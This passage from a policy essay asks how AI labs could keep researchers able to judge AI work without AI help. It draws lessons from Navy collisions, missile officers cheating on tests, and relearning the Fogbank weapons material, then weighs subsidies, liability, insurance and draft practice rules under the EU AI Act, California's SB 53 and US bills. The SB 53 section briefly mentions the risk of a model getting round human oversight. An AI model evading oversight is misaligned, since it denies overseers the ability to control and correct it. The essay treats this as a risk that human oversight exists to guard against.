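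A current navigation certification offered little protection, because the exercises did not test the skills that failed. They did not cover tracking nearby ships, which the Fitzgerald's crew did badly, or dealing with a steering fault, which confused the McCain's crew. Many of the assessors' questions had yes-or-no answers. When assessors tested the Fitzgerald's crew in February 2017, they noted poor communication beside most of the exercises but left the pattern out of their summary.

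The more advanced surface warfare exercises required some teamwork between the bridge and the combat information centre, the room where sailors track other vessels. If the crews had kept their surface warfare certification up to date, assessors might have noticed how badly the two groups worked together. The official findings do not support a stronger claim about the lapses. Douglas Crowder, a former commander of the Seventh Fleet, told Professional Mariner that an expired certificate did not prove that a crew had stopped training, and that training alone could not explain the collisions.

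### Taking waivers away from the fleet

The Navy cancelled all the mitigation plans in October 2017 and began assessing whether each ship based in Japan was fit to sail. According to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019), any operation outside the standards for surface ships now requires notifying a four-star fleet commander, one of the Navy's most senior officers. Requiring notice is weaker than requiring permission, but a fleet can no longer make a habit of exceptions without a senior officer knowing.

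In 2018, the U.S. Navy announced a separate command to ensure the readiness of ships based in Japan. Reviewers had wanted one because a commander who must both prepare ships and use them tends to neglect the preparation. A lab that lets project leaders excuse their own teams from practice would have the same problem, since a leader whose project is late benefits from every exemption. Someone who does not depend on the project's output should decide on exemptions instead.

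Complete separation also has a drawback, because an official who loses nothing when a project stops may refuse an exemption even when a lab needs all its researchers to fix a dangerous fault. The Navy's rule allows exemptions but leaves the decision to someone senior enough to answer for the consequences. In a lab, that person would probably be the chief executive, who also wants to beat the lab's rivals, so a lab would have more need than the Navy to report its exemptions to someone outside.

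Outside assessors are also useful because units are poor judges of themselves. When inspectors watched crews do maintenance checks, the crews had recorded on average only 18% of the equipment faults that the inspectors found. This figure measures record-keeping about machinery, but the Navy's reviewers thought it also suggested large gaps in what crews knew.

Assessment takes time away from practice, however. A ship could face up to 238 inspections, certifications and assistance visits in 36 months, or about one every five days. Some visiting teams fixed faults themselves, which helped the crew in the short term but made it harder to tell what the crew could do alone. Others softened their reports because they did not want to get sailors into trouble.

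The reviewers also recommended a log of each officer's time on the bridge, and the Navy introduced a logbook for this in 2018. Like the recent-work rules for pilots, it counts work without measuring skill. In early 2018, the Navy also tested skill directly by giving 164 officers who were already qualified to run a bridge a fairly short set of simulator and written checks. Only 27 finished without concerns, while 108 raised some concerns and 29 raised significant ones.

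Congress also barred the Navy from basing cruisers, destroyers and several other types of ship overseas for more than ten years at a time. The limit mainly protects the ships, because the Navy had often put off their heavier maintenance until they returned home. It may also help crews indirectly, since long repairs had reduced their training time.

Reviews since then have found that the Navy is still short of trained people and of good information about them. Maurer (2026), in *Military Readiness*, summarised the GAO's recent work for the Senate. In 2024, the GAO found that the Navy could not accurately identify gaps in sailors' skill and experience because its crewing data were unreliable, and that it did not track how many sailors assigned to a ship were unavailable for duty. In a survey of ships' seconds-in-command, 63% said it was at least moderately difficult to complete repairs at sea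 with the sailors they had.

In 2025, the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship, without injuries. The Navy's investigators named fatigue as a key factor, and crew members described a "just get it done" atmosphere, much like the "can-do" culture that the reviewers had criticised in 2017. One collision isn't enough to judge whether the reforms in Japan worked, but the armed forces have been slow to act on auditors' recommendations. The GAO reports that Maurer covered made nearly 200 across all the services, and more than 150 still needed action in March 2026.

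### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

The Air Force had a different problem with its nuclear missile officers, who took their tests on schedule and got excellent marks. These officers work in pairs in underground control centres and would launch the missiles if the president ordered it. Because they never do this for real, the Air Force relied heavily on simulators and monthly written tests to check that they knew the procedures.

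In January 2014, investigators looking into illegal drugs discovered that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing test answers, some by text message. The Air Force eventually implicated about half of the roughly 190 launch officers at the base for cheating or for knowing about it and not reporting it.

Most of the officers could probably have reached the 90% pass mark honestly. When the Air Force retested its launch officers after discovering the cheating, the great majority passed. But commanders had been using the scores to decide whom to promote, and so many officers scored 100% that anyone who got 95% looked like a failure. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, concluded that the officers had cheated to get perfect scores, not to pass.

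Commanders could therefore no longer learn much about skill from the test scores. An officer with 100% might have known every procedure or might have got the answers from a friend. Commanders also had little reason to look closely, because high marks made their own units look good. The Air Force removed nine officers from leadership posts at the base, and the commander of the missile wing resigned. The Air Force also made the monthly tests pass or fail, so that officers had nothing to gain by raising a 95 to a 100.

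Exams can affect careers and still be informative, as Gray and colleagues found with doctors' first certification exam. An outside board sets that exam, and doctors take it under supervision. At Malmstrom, by contrast, colleagues who lived and worked together took the same tests every month, and their own commanders rewarded tiny differences in scores.

A lab that tested its own staff and used the scores in promotions would resemble Malmstrom more than a medical board. Even a good score can reduce practice. One officer on the Fitzgerald told investigators that, under the previous captain, anyone who scored 100% on the test of navigation rules could skip later training sessions and tests on them. Under a similar rule, a researcher with a perfect score in March might not practise for the rest of the year.

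Caosun and Aral's proposal to tie part of managers' pay to how well their teams work without AI carries the same danger. It would give managers a reason to schedule practice, but also a reason to coach people for the test or overlook cheating. A lab could reduce the temptation by having outsiders run the tests and telling managers only whether their team passed. Managers would then know less about which researchers needed more practice, and researchers well above the pass mark would have little reason to improve.

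## Public funding and liability as ways to make practice pay

A government could make practice cheaper for labs by paying for the research time they give up, or make skipping it more expensive by having them pay for more of the harm when their people miss an error. Labs would then decide how their researchers should practise, instead of the government setting hours or exams.

The earlier payoff table gives a rough idea of the amounts. A lab ended up 3 units better off by skipping practice, whatever its rival did, so a yearly payment of slightly more than 3 units to each lab that practised would persuade both to do so. The payments would cost the public a little over 6 units and prevent the 32 units of harm that outsiders suffer when both labs skip. Liability would work by making a lab bear more of the harm from its own errors. With the same numbers, a lab would practise once it bore more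 than a quarter of that harm.

Paying only for researchers' time would not be enough, because most of what a lab gives up in the table is its lead. If a lab has 1,000 researchers who each cost it $1 million a year, half a day of practice a week costs $100 million a year in pay. A lab that expected to lose customers to a faster rival would want more than that. Only the lab knows how much it expects to lose, and it would gain by exaggerating.

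### Paying weapons designers to practise

The nearest precedent for publicly funded practice of a research skill is at the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Until 1992, their designers could test their predictions of how a new device would explode by setting it off underground. The United States has held no explosive tests since, and for years the laboratories mostly maintained existing weapons instead of designing new ones.

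In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that a country could lose the ability to design nuclear weapons. They drew on interviews with designers and on the history of how the bomb spread. Designers told them that computer models did not fully capture an explosion, so people had to judge when to trust a model, a skill they learned over years of working with experienced colleagues. Countries that knew a good deal about earlier bombs still needed years to build their own. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned it, a later attempt would be closer to reinvention than to copying.

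Designers have an interest in believing that nobody can easily replace them, and new nuclear powers were also slow because they had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium. But the designers' description of their skill is close to what a lab needs from people who supervise AI. Records of an AI's experiments preserve what the AI did, but not the judgement of someone who would have seen that a result was too good to be true.

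The U.S. Code's *Stockpile stewardship program* requires the government to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. In 2015, Congress added a programme specifically for practice. The U.S. Code's *Stockpile responsiveness program* requires the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons laboratories, to "continually exercise" every capability needed to design, certify, produce and deploy nuclear weapons. Teams can do this by building prototypes, flight-testing them, and planning how they would certify a weapon without a nuclear explosion. The programme must pass on "direct experience" from one generation of designers to the next. It also aims to keep the ability to build prototypes of other countries' weapons, if intelligence agencies need them.

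The provision was section 2538b of Title 50 until December 2025, when Congress moved it to section 6131 of Title 10. Notes to the U.S. Code show that Congress also changed how often the laboratories must demonstrate their capabilities, from "periodically" to "continually".

The programme received $69 million in fiscal year 2025 and $70 million in 2026, plus $80 million from a 2025 tax law, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The department's 2027 request is $153 million in one table and $175 million in another, apparently because someone swapped two rows. The programme's regular 2026 budget was about 2% of NNSA's funding for stockpile research, technology and engineering. For an AI researcher, 2% of a 40-hour week would be 48 minutes of practice. But weapons designers also get practice from their ordinary work, since NNSA has seven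 warhead modernisation programmes under way.

No public evaluation seems to have tested whether the programme keeps designers skilled. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) reports that the agency began analysing its science and technology workforce needs but did not finish. The government asked for practice without finding out how well people could do the work, as it did with manual flying at airlines.

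The programme is also moving closer to weapons production. For 2027, NNSA plans to place it in a new group called Rapid and Advanced Capabilities. The Department of Energy attributes this move to "a priority to exercise the nuclear weapon design-build-test cycle". *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that the group's mission includes delivering new weapons faster. The group follows an instruction from Congress to set up a rapid capabilities programme, whose projects aim to produce a first weapon within five years of starting, according to the U.S. Code's *Rapid capabilities program*.

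Weapon designers probably learn more from working on a weapon that someone intends to build than from an exercise. But when one budget pays for both practice and products, managers under pressure can favour the products. AI labs with public money for practice would have a similar incentive to choose projects that improved their next model. Practice would then cost the labs less, but the public would be paying for part of their race to build better models.

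### What it cost to relearn Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped production in the 1990s, and needed it again when NNSA began refurbishing the warheads in 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that NNSA had kept few records of how to make the material, and that almost everyone who knew how had retired or left. The old production facilities were gone, apart from a pilot plant that could make small amounts.

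NNSA saw the danger early and planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant, and researchers would look for a substitute that was easier to make.

All of this went wrong to some degree. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. Work in the pilot plant stopped after 2003 because NNSA moved the money to programmes it considered more urgent. When work resumed in 2004, staff discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the material's quality. NNSA had dropped the substitute at the start, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, although its own review of an earlier warhead had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

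In March 2007, NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. The GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million.

| What the money paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited | $24 million |

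The last item included keeping up the skills of the technicians who would assemble the warheads. NNSA paid to keep these technicians in practice because another group's skill had disappeared.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to press reports that treated the delay as proof of vanishing expertise. It argued that the GAO had shown that NNSA managed the work terribly, not that it lacked technical expertise. In answers the Center published, NNSA acknowledged that retirements had made the restart harder, but said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Poor management and lost expertise both seem to have mattered. Better managers would have opened the plant on time, but they would have needed less time if anyone had still known how to make the material.

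A 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* gave a further reason for the difficulty. The original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which the new plant's cleaner process removed. Better records might not have prevented this, because the original workers did not know that the impurity mattered and so could not have written it down. Continuous production might have helped, since workers would probably have noticed the quality change when the ingredient changed.

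The $69 million is about what the Stockpile Responsiveness Program received for 2026, before allowing for inflation. If practice prevented one Fogbank every ten years, it would save far less than it cost. The programme makes financial sense only if it prevents something much worse, such as discovering a fault in a deployed warhead that nobody knows how to correct. For AI labs too, occasional repairs would probably cost less than years of practice, so the case for practice depends on rare and expensive failures.

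### Levies and relabelled training

A government could also raise the money from the labs through a training levy, a small tax that employers can get back by training their staff. A lab that skipped practice would not get the money back, so the levy would reduce the advantage of skipping.

Since April 2017, large employers in Britain have paid an apprenticeship levy of 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million, and those in England can spend the money on apprenticeships. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell by about a quarter in the first full academic year, though the government changed other apprenticeship rules around the same time. In 2019, the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that some employers had replaced existing professional development schemes, such as graduate training in accountancy, with apprenticeships, so they got public support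 for training that they might have provided anyway.

Labs could relabel ordinary work as practice even more easily than as training, because training at least involves a course. A lab could count a researcher's afternoon with a notebook as practice, or time spent waiting for agents to finish. It could also claim funding for the few researchers who already work by hand from habit. Paying labs for their researchers' results on a test taken without AI would prevent most of this, but it would also give labs a financial reason to help their staff cheat, so outsiders would have to run the test.

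### Paying for experts outside the labs

Public money could instead keep some experts in practice outside the labs. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give an economic reason for this in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing power grows, but the cost of checking the result falls much less because checking depends on people's time. Firms then find it profitable to use unchecked work, and others bear much of the risk.

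The supply of people who can check AI also shrinks. AI takes over the junior work through which people used to become experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Existing experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. No single firm has much reason to stop this, since other firms can hire the people it trains. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat the means of checking AI as a public good, something that benefits everyone but that markets provide too little of.

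A public reserve of human experts would be one way to apply this. A government might employ 200 researchers to reproduce important safety results from the labs without using AI for the substance of the work. At an assumed $500,000 each, they would cost $100 million a year, excluding computing power, which is what half a day of practice a week would cost the imaginary lab with 1,000 researchers. Their ordinary work would keep them in practice, so nobody would need to set aside time for it or persuade them to stop using agents. They could also write and mark exams for researchers at the labs, and the reserve could hire junior people who no longer get to run experiments elsewhere.

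But the reserve would be less useful in an emergency. A lab that had to withdraw its model would need people who knew its code, and outsiders might take weeks to learn it. Members of the reserve would also fall behind on methods unless labs gave them access to unreleased models, and the best of them would get offers from labs. Having researchers spend a year in the reserve and then return to their employers would help with both problems, but labs may not want a rival's employee examining their results.

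Catalini and colleagues also want governments to speed up access to "synthetic practice", meaning exercises that AI creates. For example, an AI could produce hundreds of experiment records with hidden faults for a researcher to find unaided. This would still count as practice in the sense used here, because the researcher does the substance of the work. It would be much cheaper than running real experiments, and a government could give the exercises to every lab. Someone would have to check that the exercises included faults unlike those AI usually generates, since the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study gained little from training on familiar failures.

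### Accepting liability to prove skill

Subsidies don't help customers tell which firms have kept their people skilled. Bauer starts from the problem that when AI makes every firm's work look good, clients can't judge from the work whether anyone at the firm could cope if the AI failed. Bauer cites a study by Galdin and Silbert of an online job market where, once language models became available, written applications almost stopped predicting who would complete a job. They estimate that without the information applications used to provide, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

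A firm can respond by promising to pay if something goes wrong. The promise costs a skilled firm less, because its people rescue more of the tasks that the AI gets wrong. For each task, the firm's expected payment is

θ × π × (1 − ρ) × L

where *π* is again the AI's failure rate, *ρ* is the chance that the firm's people rescue a failed task, *θ* is the chance that a client can prove the firm was at fault, and *L* is the amount promised.

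If an AI fails on 10% of large contracts and clients can prove fault in half the failures that aren't rescued, a firm that promises $10 million for each proven failure expects to pay $100,000 per contract if it rescues 80% of failures, and $400,000 if it rescues only 20%. If clients will pay $300,000 more for the skilled firm, only that firm gains by making the promise. The same is true of any promise between $7.5 million and $30 million, so clients can treat a promise in that range as evidence of skill without testing anyone.

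Bauer's full model has firms at every level of skill. The least skilled promise nothing. Above them, more skilled firms promise more, and the most skilled may all promise the highest amount that the law or their finances allow. Let *X* be the extra amount that clients would pay for certain rescue over no chance of rescue. The difference between the promises of a more skilled and a less skilled firm in the middle group is then

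[X/(θπ)] × ln[(1 − ρ of the less skilled)/(1 − ρ of the more skilled)]

In the example, *X* is $500,000, so the firm that rescues 80% of failures has to promise about $13.9 million more than the one that rescues 20%. This is more than the minimum would be if there were only two firms, because each firm also has to promise more than those just below it.

In Bauer's model, a more reliable AI would not change this difference. If the AI failed 1% of the time instead of 10%, each firm would expect to pay a tenth as much on any given promise. But clients would also need a rescue only a tenth as often, so *X* would fall to $50,000 and the two effects would cancel. Clients would pay only $30,000 more for the skilled firm instead of $300,000, so firms would have less reason to keep their people skilled.

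Bauer's paper is a working paper. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and has published a practitioner's book based on this line of research, and discloses both interests. The paper relies on two earlier papers by Bauer for the basic signalling result, and its parameters, like those behind Bauer's engagement figures, are illustrative. It is therefore good evidence about the conditions needed for liability to reveal skill, but weak evidence about how often it does.

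### Where the signal fails

When fault is hard to prove, a promise to compensate clients costs any firm little. If clients can prove fault only half the time, a firm has to promise at least twice the loss to compensate them on average. Courts may refuse to enforce such a promise. US courts generally reject agreed damages that are unreasonably large compared with the loss, so Bauer assumes that firms there can promise no more than the loss. English courts allow more if the client has a legitimate interest to protect, and Bauer uses three times the loss as a central value.

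Firms also can't credibly promise money they don't have. Bauer looked at five occupations in both Britain and the United States and found that a promise could fully compensate clients in only two of the ten cases, British software development and British auditing. In British legal research and radiology, the law would allow a large enough promise, but firms could not afford it.

Suing also has to be worth the money. American clients usually pay their own lawyers even if they win, so they may never sue over a small promise. Class actions, in which many people sue together, make small losses worth pursuing, but contracts between businesses often prevent them by requiring arbitration. In some fields the individual firm or professional does not pay at all. England's National Health Service pools the cost of negligence claims without charging individual providers according to their skill, so patients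 could learn nothing about a provider's skill from its promise.

A law that makes every firm accept some minimum liability does not reliably solve this. It can stop the least skilled firms from promising nothing, but it also pushes other firms' promises up towards the maximum, where clients can't tell the most skilled firms apart. Better records make fault easier to prove, so highly skilled firms can distinguish themselves with smaller promises, but some less skilled firms that used to promise something will promise nothing.

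The model fits AI labs less well than it fits radiologists or accountants. Someone who hires an accountant wants a particular job done properly, and may pay more for an accountant who can do it without AI. A company that buys access to an AI system mostly cares whether the system works. If a lab's researchers misjudge the system's safety, many of the people harmed may have no contract with the lab, so its liability to them would have to come from negligence law or a new statute. Such liability could still persuade a lab to keep its researchers practised, even if customers learned nothing from it about the researchers' skill.

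Proving fault would be especially difficult in AI research. Suppose a lab releases a model because its researchers misread a safety test, and the model causes an accident two years later. The victims would have to show that the researchers misread the test, that practised researchers would have read it correctly, and that the lab would then have held the model back. Labs might have detailed records of what their agents did, which would help prove the first point. Records of how well their researchers work without AI would help prove the second.

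Records of test results could also discourage a lab from testing its researchers at all, because anyone suing the lab could use a poor result as evidence. Airline pilots similarly feared that flight data would be used against them. If a lab had no recent test results, a court could presume that its researchers were out of practice, so that avoiding tests would not protect the lab.

### What insurers could add

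An insurer could charge a lab less if its researchers did well in tests taken without AI. The lab would gain from practice every year, without waiting for an accident or court case, and the insurer would have its own reason to make sure the tests were honest. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete increasingly on their ability to price, insure and guarantee what AI systems do, an approach they call "Liability-as-a-Service".

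Insurance weakens the incentive unless the premium depends on skill. In the contract example, the unskilled firm expected to pay $300,000 more than the skilled one. If an insurer covers 90% of any payment and charges both firms the same premium, the difference falls to $30,000. A larger deductible, the part of each loss that the firm pays itself, would restore some of the difference.

Insurers may struggle to set such a premium for labs. Car insurers have data on millions of drivers, but there are only a few leading labs, and their models and methods change every few months. An insurer would also need evidence that people who do well in unaided tests prevent accidents, and nobody has that yet. Insurers might start with smaller and more frequent losses, such as a lab's agents damaging a customer's systems, where they could compare test results with claims.

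### Harms too large for a lab to pay

A lab cannot pay more for an accident than everything it owns, however large the harm. Suppose skipping practice adds 0.1 percentage points to a lab's yearly chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The added expected damage is $100 billion a year. If the lab is worth $1 trillion and victims can prove fault half the time, it expects to pay only $500 million a year of that, or half a per cent.

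Even so, that could be enough to make the lab practise. In the earlier example, half a day of practice a week cost $100 million a year in pay, so the lab would practise unless it thought the lead it gained by skipping was worth more than $400 million a year. A lab worth $10 billion would expect to pay $5 million and would probably skip. The calculation also exaggerates the effect of liability on the larger lab. An accident on that scale might destroy its business without any lawsuit, so its owners already have much of this incentive to avoid one.

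Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed making AI companies pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. If a model caused limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the harm that might have followed. The company could afford these damages and would have a reason to prevent the next accident. But judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and some disasters may come without a smaller accident first.

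The US nuclear power industry shares the cost of large accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator buys insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, every operator contributes up to a limit. Sharing the cost weakens each operator's reason to train its own people, but gives the other operators a reason to care how well it trains them. If the few leading AI labs had a similar scheme, each would pay a large part of the bill for a rival's accident, and might insist on seeing how the rival's researchers performed without AI.

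A shared fund would still run out in a large enough disaster, and the public would bear the remaining losses. Public spending on practice doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay afterwards. In the same example, a programme that removed a hundredth of the added risk would be worth $1 billion a year, several times what the United States plans to spend on keeping its weapons designers in practice. But legislators would have to approve the money every year without seeing the disasters it prevented, and NNSA stopped paying for work in its pilot plant even though it had identified Fogbank as one of its greatest risks.

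## What a practice rule for AI developers could require and how it could be checked

Subsidies and liability would leave each lab to decide how its researchers practise. A rule could set an amount of practice or a standard of unaided skill, and give someone the power to check compliance. No AI law in force seems to require either, and no leading lab seems to have published a policy that does. Some laws and bills contain wording that a regulator could use to require practice, although several of them barely apply to research inside a lab.

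### Where a practice duty could fit

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff have enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The duty took effect in February 2025, according to Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues' *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). A company could easily meet it while employing researchers who can't design an experiment without AI.

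Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator could read "competence" as including the ability to judge the AI's work unaided, which makes Article 26 the most natural place in the Act for a practice duty. But AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and AI built solely for scientific research.

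The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to give the people responsible for managing those risks enough staff, money and computing power. A later edition of the code could add a promise to give them enough practice.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. It also requires them to follow what they publish. A lab could promise in that document to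 keep its researchers able to notice such a model, and the state could enforce that promise.

California's SB 53 does not require a lab to promise to keep its researchers practised. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53 and also lacks this requirement.

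Congress is considering three main bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, offers the clearest basis for a practice rule because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". It would also place government evaluators inside labs to test models before they are used internally.

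CAISI could argue that oversight means little if the overseers can't judge the work without the AI they oversee. A lab could reply that it meets the requirement by having a person approve each decision, whatever that person's skill. Congress could prevent this dispute by naming unaided skill in the bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties for violations. They also describe their proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so a state could adopt its own practice rule.

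The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Most of the research would be done by then, but the regulator could make approval depend on whether practised people had judged the safety tests. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, and a Commerce Department official would set the framework's minimum contents, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards. The official could therefore probably require labs to describe how their researchers practise, but not how much they must practise.

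A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators request a lab's internal figures on AI-assisted development. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that these include estimates of how much work the lab completes without human review. A regulator could learn from such figures how much the lab relies on its AI, but not whether anyone there could do the work without it.

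Disclosure may be the easiest of these duties to pass into law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose comparison runs to June 2026, finds that state bills became law when they matched what companies already did, while the most demanding bills failed. No lab has a practice rule that a bill could copy. But the politics have changed since June, and Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE and MONITOR bills the strongest and most comprehensive so far.

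### Four designs

A legislature would first have to decide which companies to cover. The July version of FRONTIER has a top tier for developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies qualify. A practice rule could use the same tier. Smaller developers would be exempt, but they have fewer researchers to spare and are less likely to be the first to build a dangerous model.

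The next table compares four kinds of rule for a team of 50, with assumed amounts of work.

| | Time quota | Unaided projects | Pass mark | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 52 hours a quarter each | Two experiments a year each, from question to conclusion | One supervised test a quarter each | A quarterly report on practice and unaided results |
| Whom it covers | Everyone who designs or judges experiments | People who run experiments | People who approve safety results or can stop a training run | The whole lab |
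| Hours a year | 10,400 | 8,000, at 80 hours a project | 1,600, plus the practice people need to pass | A few hundred |
| What it misses | Whether the hours teach anything | Skill at judging other people's work | Skills that the test leaves out | Labs that report doing nothing |
| Who may waive it | Chief executive briefly, then the regulator | Regulator, when a project overruns | Nobody, but people can retake the test | Nobody |

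A time quota is the easiest rule to understand and audit, but researchers could fill the hours with familiar exercises, which seem to do pilots little good. Waivers from a quota are fairly harmless because people can make up missed hours in the next quarter.

Counting projects instead of hours would partly prevent researchers from meeting the requirement with easy work. A researcher who takes an experiment from question to conclusion has to choose what to measure, find out why the code fails and decide whether to believe the result. A lab could shrink its projects until each took an afternoon, so the rule would need a test of what counts as a project. For example, researchers could record their design and prediction before they start, then explain the result to an outsider in a short interview. Senior researchers who mainly judge other people's experiments could review a finished experiment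 without AI help instead of running their own.

If the rule set a pass mark, a lab could let researchers use AI freely in their daily work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of competitive programmers, cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology committee that suggested the same approach for students, who could use AI freely on assignments in courses whose main assessment bans it. Researchers who failed would keep their jobs but lose the right to approve safety results alone. A waiver would defeat the purpose, since it would certify someone who had not shown the skill.

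A disclosure rule is the least burdensome option, because it requires a lab to report how much its researchers practise but doesn't require them to practise at all. The reports would have an effect only if recruits, customers, insurers or legislators acted on them. Labs would also choose flattering measures, so a regulator would have to define what counts as an hour of practice and which test results labs must publish.

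These designs work better together. A pass mark suits the few people whose judgement matters most, a quota makes the lab give them time to prepare, and disclosure lets outsiders see whether either is working.

### A draft rule for a team of 50

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and 50 of them design safety experiments, judge the results or decide whether to stop a training run. A rule for those 50 with a practice share of *p* = 0.1 might read as follows.

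1. Each member of the team does 52 hours of practice every quarter, a tenth of thirteen 40-hour weeks.
2. At least 40 of those hours go to one project that the member takes from question to conclusion. The member records the design and the expected result before starting, and does not repeat a similar project within a year.
3. AI may answer questions about syntax and documentation. It may criticise the project only after the member has recorded a conclusion.
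4. Each quarter, an outside body picks ten members at random, without notice, for a one-day test without AI. The day counts as practice.
5. A member who misses the hours or fails the test needs a second signature to approve a safety result, until they make up the hours or pass a new test.
6. In an emergency, the chief executive may suspend the hours for up to 14 days, and must tell the outside body within 24 hours. Members make up the hours in the next quarter. Only the outside body may extend the suspension.
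7. The lab publishes its practice hours, test passes and suspensions. It learns who passed each test but not their scores.

Several clauses are meant to prevent failures seen in other fields. The second signature follows the mammogram rule, which lets readers who fall behind keep working under supervision. The limit on the chief executive is there because the US Navy's fleet excused its own ships from training until waivers became routine. Commanders at Malmstrom rewarded perfect scores, which managers would have no reason to do if the scores were hidden.

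The team would practise for 10,400 hours a year, the working time of five people. This would cost $5 million a year in pay, at the $1 million per researcher assumed earlier. If the team's 50 members mattered no more to the lab's pace than any other 50, the lab would lose about half a day of progress a year, using the earlier formula with *a* = 0.3. If everyone else had to wait for the team's decisions, the lab could lose up to 36 days. It could limit the waiting by spreading the project weeks over the quarter, so that about four of the 50 were away at any time.

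The rule leaves out 950 researchers, including most of the juniors who might join the team later. A lab would eventually need to replace people who leave, so it might have to extend some of the practice hours to likely successors. Adding 50 successors would double the cost in pay.

### Whether half a day a week is enough

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) gives one of the few numerical estimates of how much practice people need. The researchers simulated 100 people who could hand work to an AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's skill started at about 0.8 and the AI's capability was 0.9. People handed over more work when the AI was better than they were and when others were handing over work, and they lost skill as they handed over more. The researchers then required a fixed share of tasks to be done without AI and recorded average skill after 200 steps.

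| Required practice | Final skill | Starting skill lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.218 | 73% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 62% |
| 30% | 0.418 | 48% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 34% |

A 20% requirement leaves people with 92% more skill than no requirement, as Park and colleagues emphasise. But people with no requirement keep very little skill, and those under the 20% requirement still lose more than three-fifths of what they started with. The 10% requirement in the draft rule prevents only about a tenth of the loss that occurs without a rule.

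The reason lies in the equation for skill. Let *H* be a person's skill, *D* the share of work they hand to AI, *g* the learning rate and *f* the forgetting rate. Leaving out a small term that lets people relearn from nothing, each step changes skill by

gH(1 − H)(1 − D) − fHD

The first part is learning, which happens only on work that people do themselves. It slows as they approach full skill, and also when they have little skill left to build on. The second part is forgetting. If people practised for a share *p* of their time and handed over everything else, learning and forgetting would balance at

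H = 1 − f(1 − p)/(gp)

The paper's baseline rates are 0.05 for learning and 0.03 for forgetting. At these rates, skill would settle at 0.4 if people practised half the time and at 0.1 if they practised 40% of the time. Below 37.5%, skill would fall almost to zero. Bauer's formula gave the same 37.5% earlier, but this doesn't confirm the figure, because both calculations happen to use a forgetting rate 0.6 times the learning rate.

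The simulated people do better than this at low levels of practice, probably because they get some unaided work even without a rule. The AI can do only about 70% of their tasks, and it breaks down 5% of the time. Researchers whose AI does nearly everything would get less unaided work. When Park and colleagues ran the simulation without a practice rule and raised the AI's capability from 0.9 to 0.95, final skill fell to 0.045. They scored GPT-4.1, from April 2025, at 0.96.

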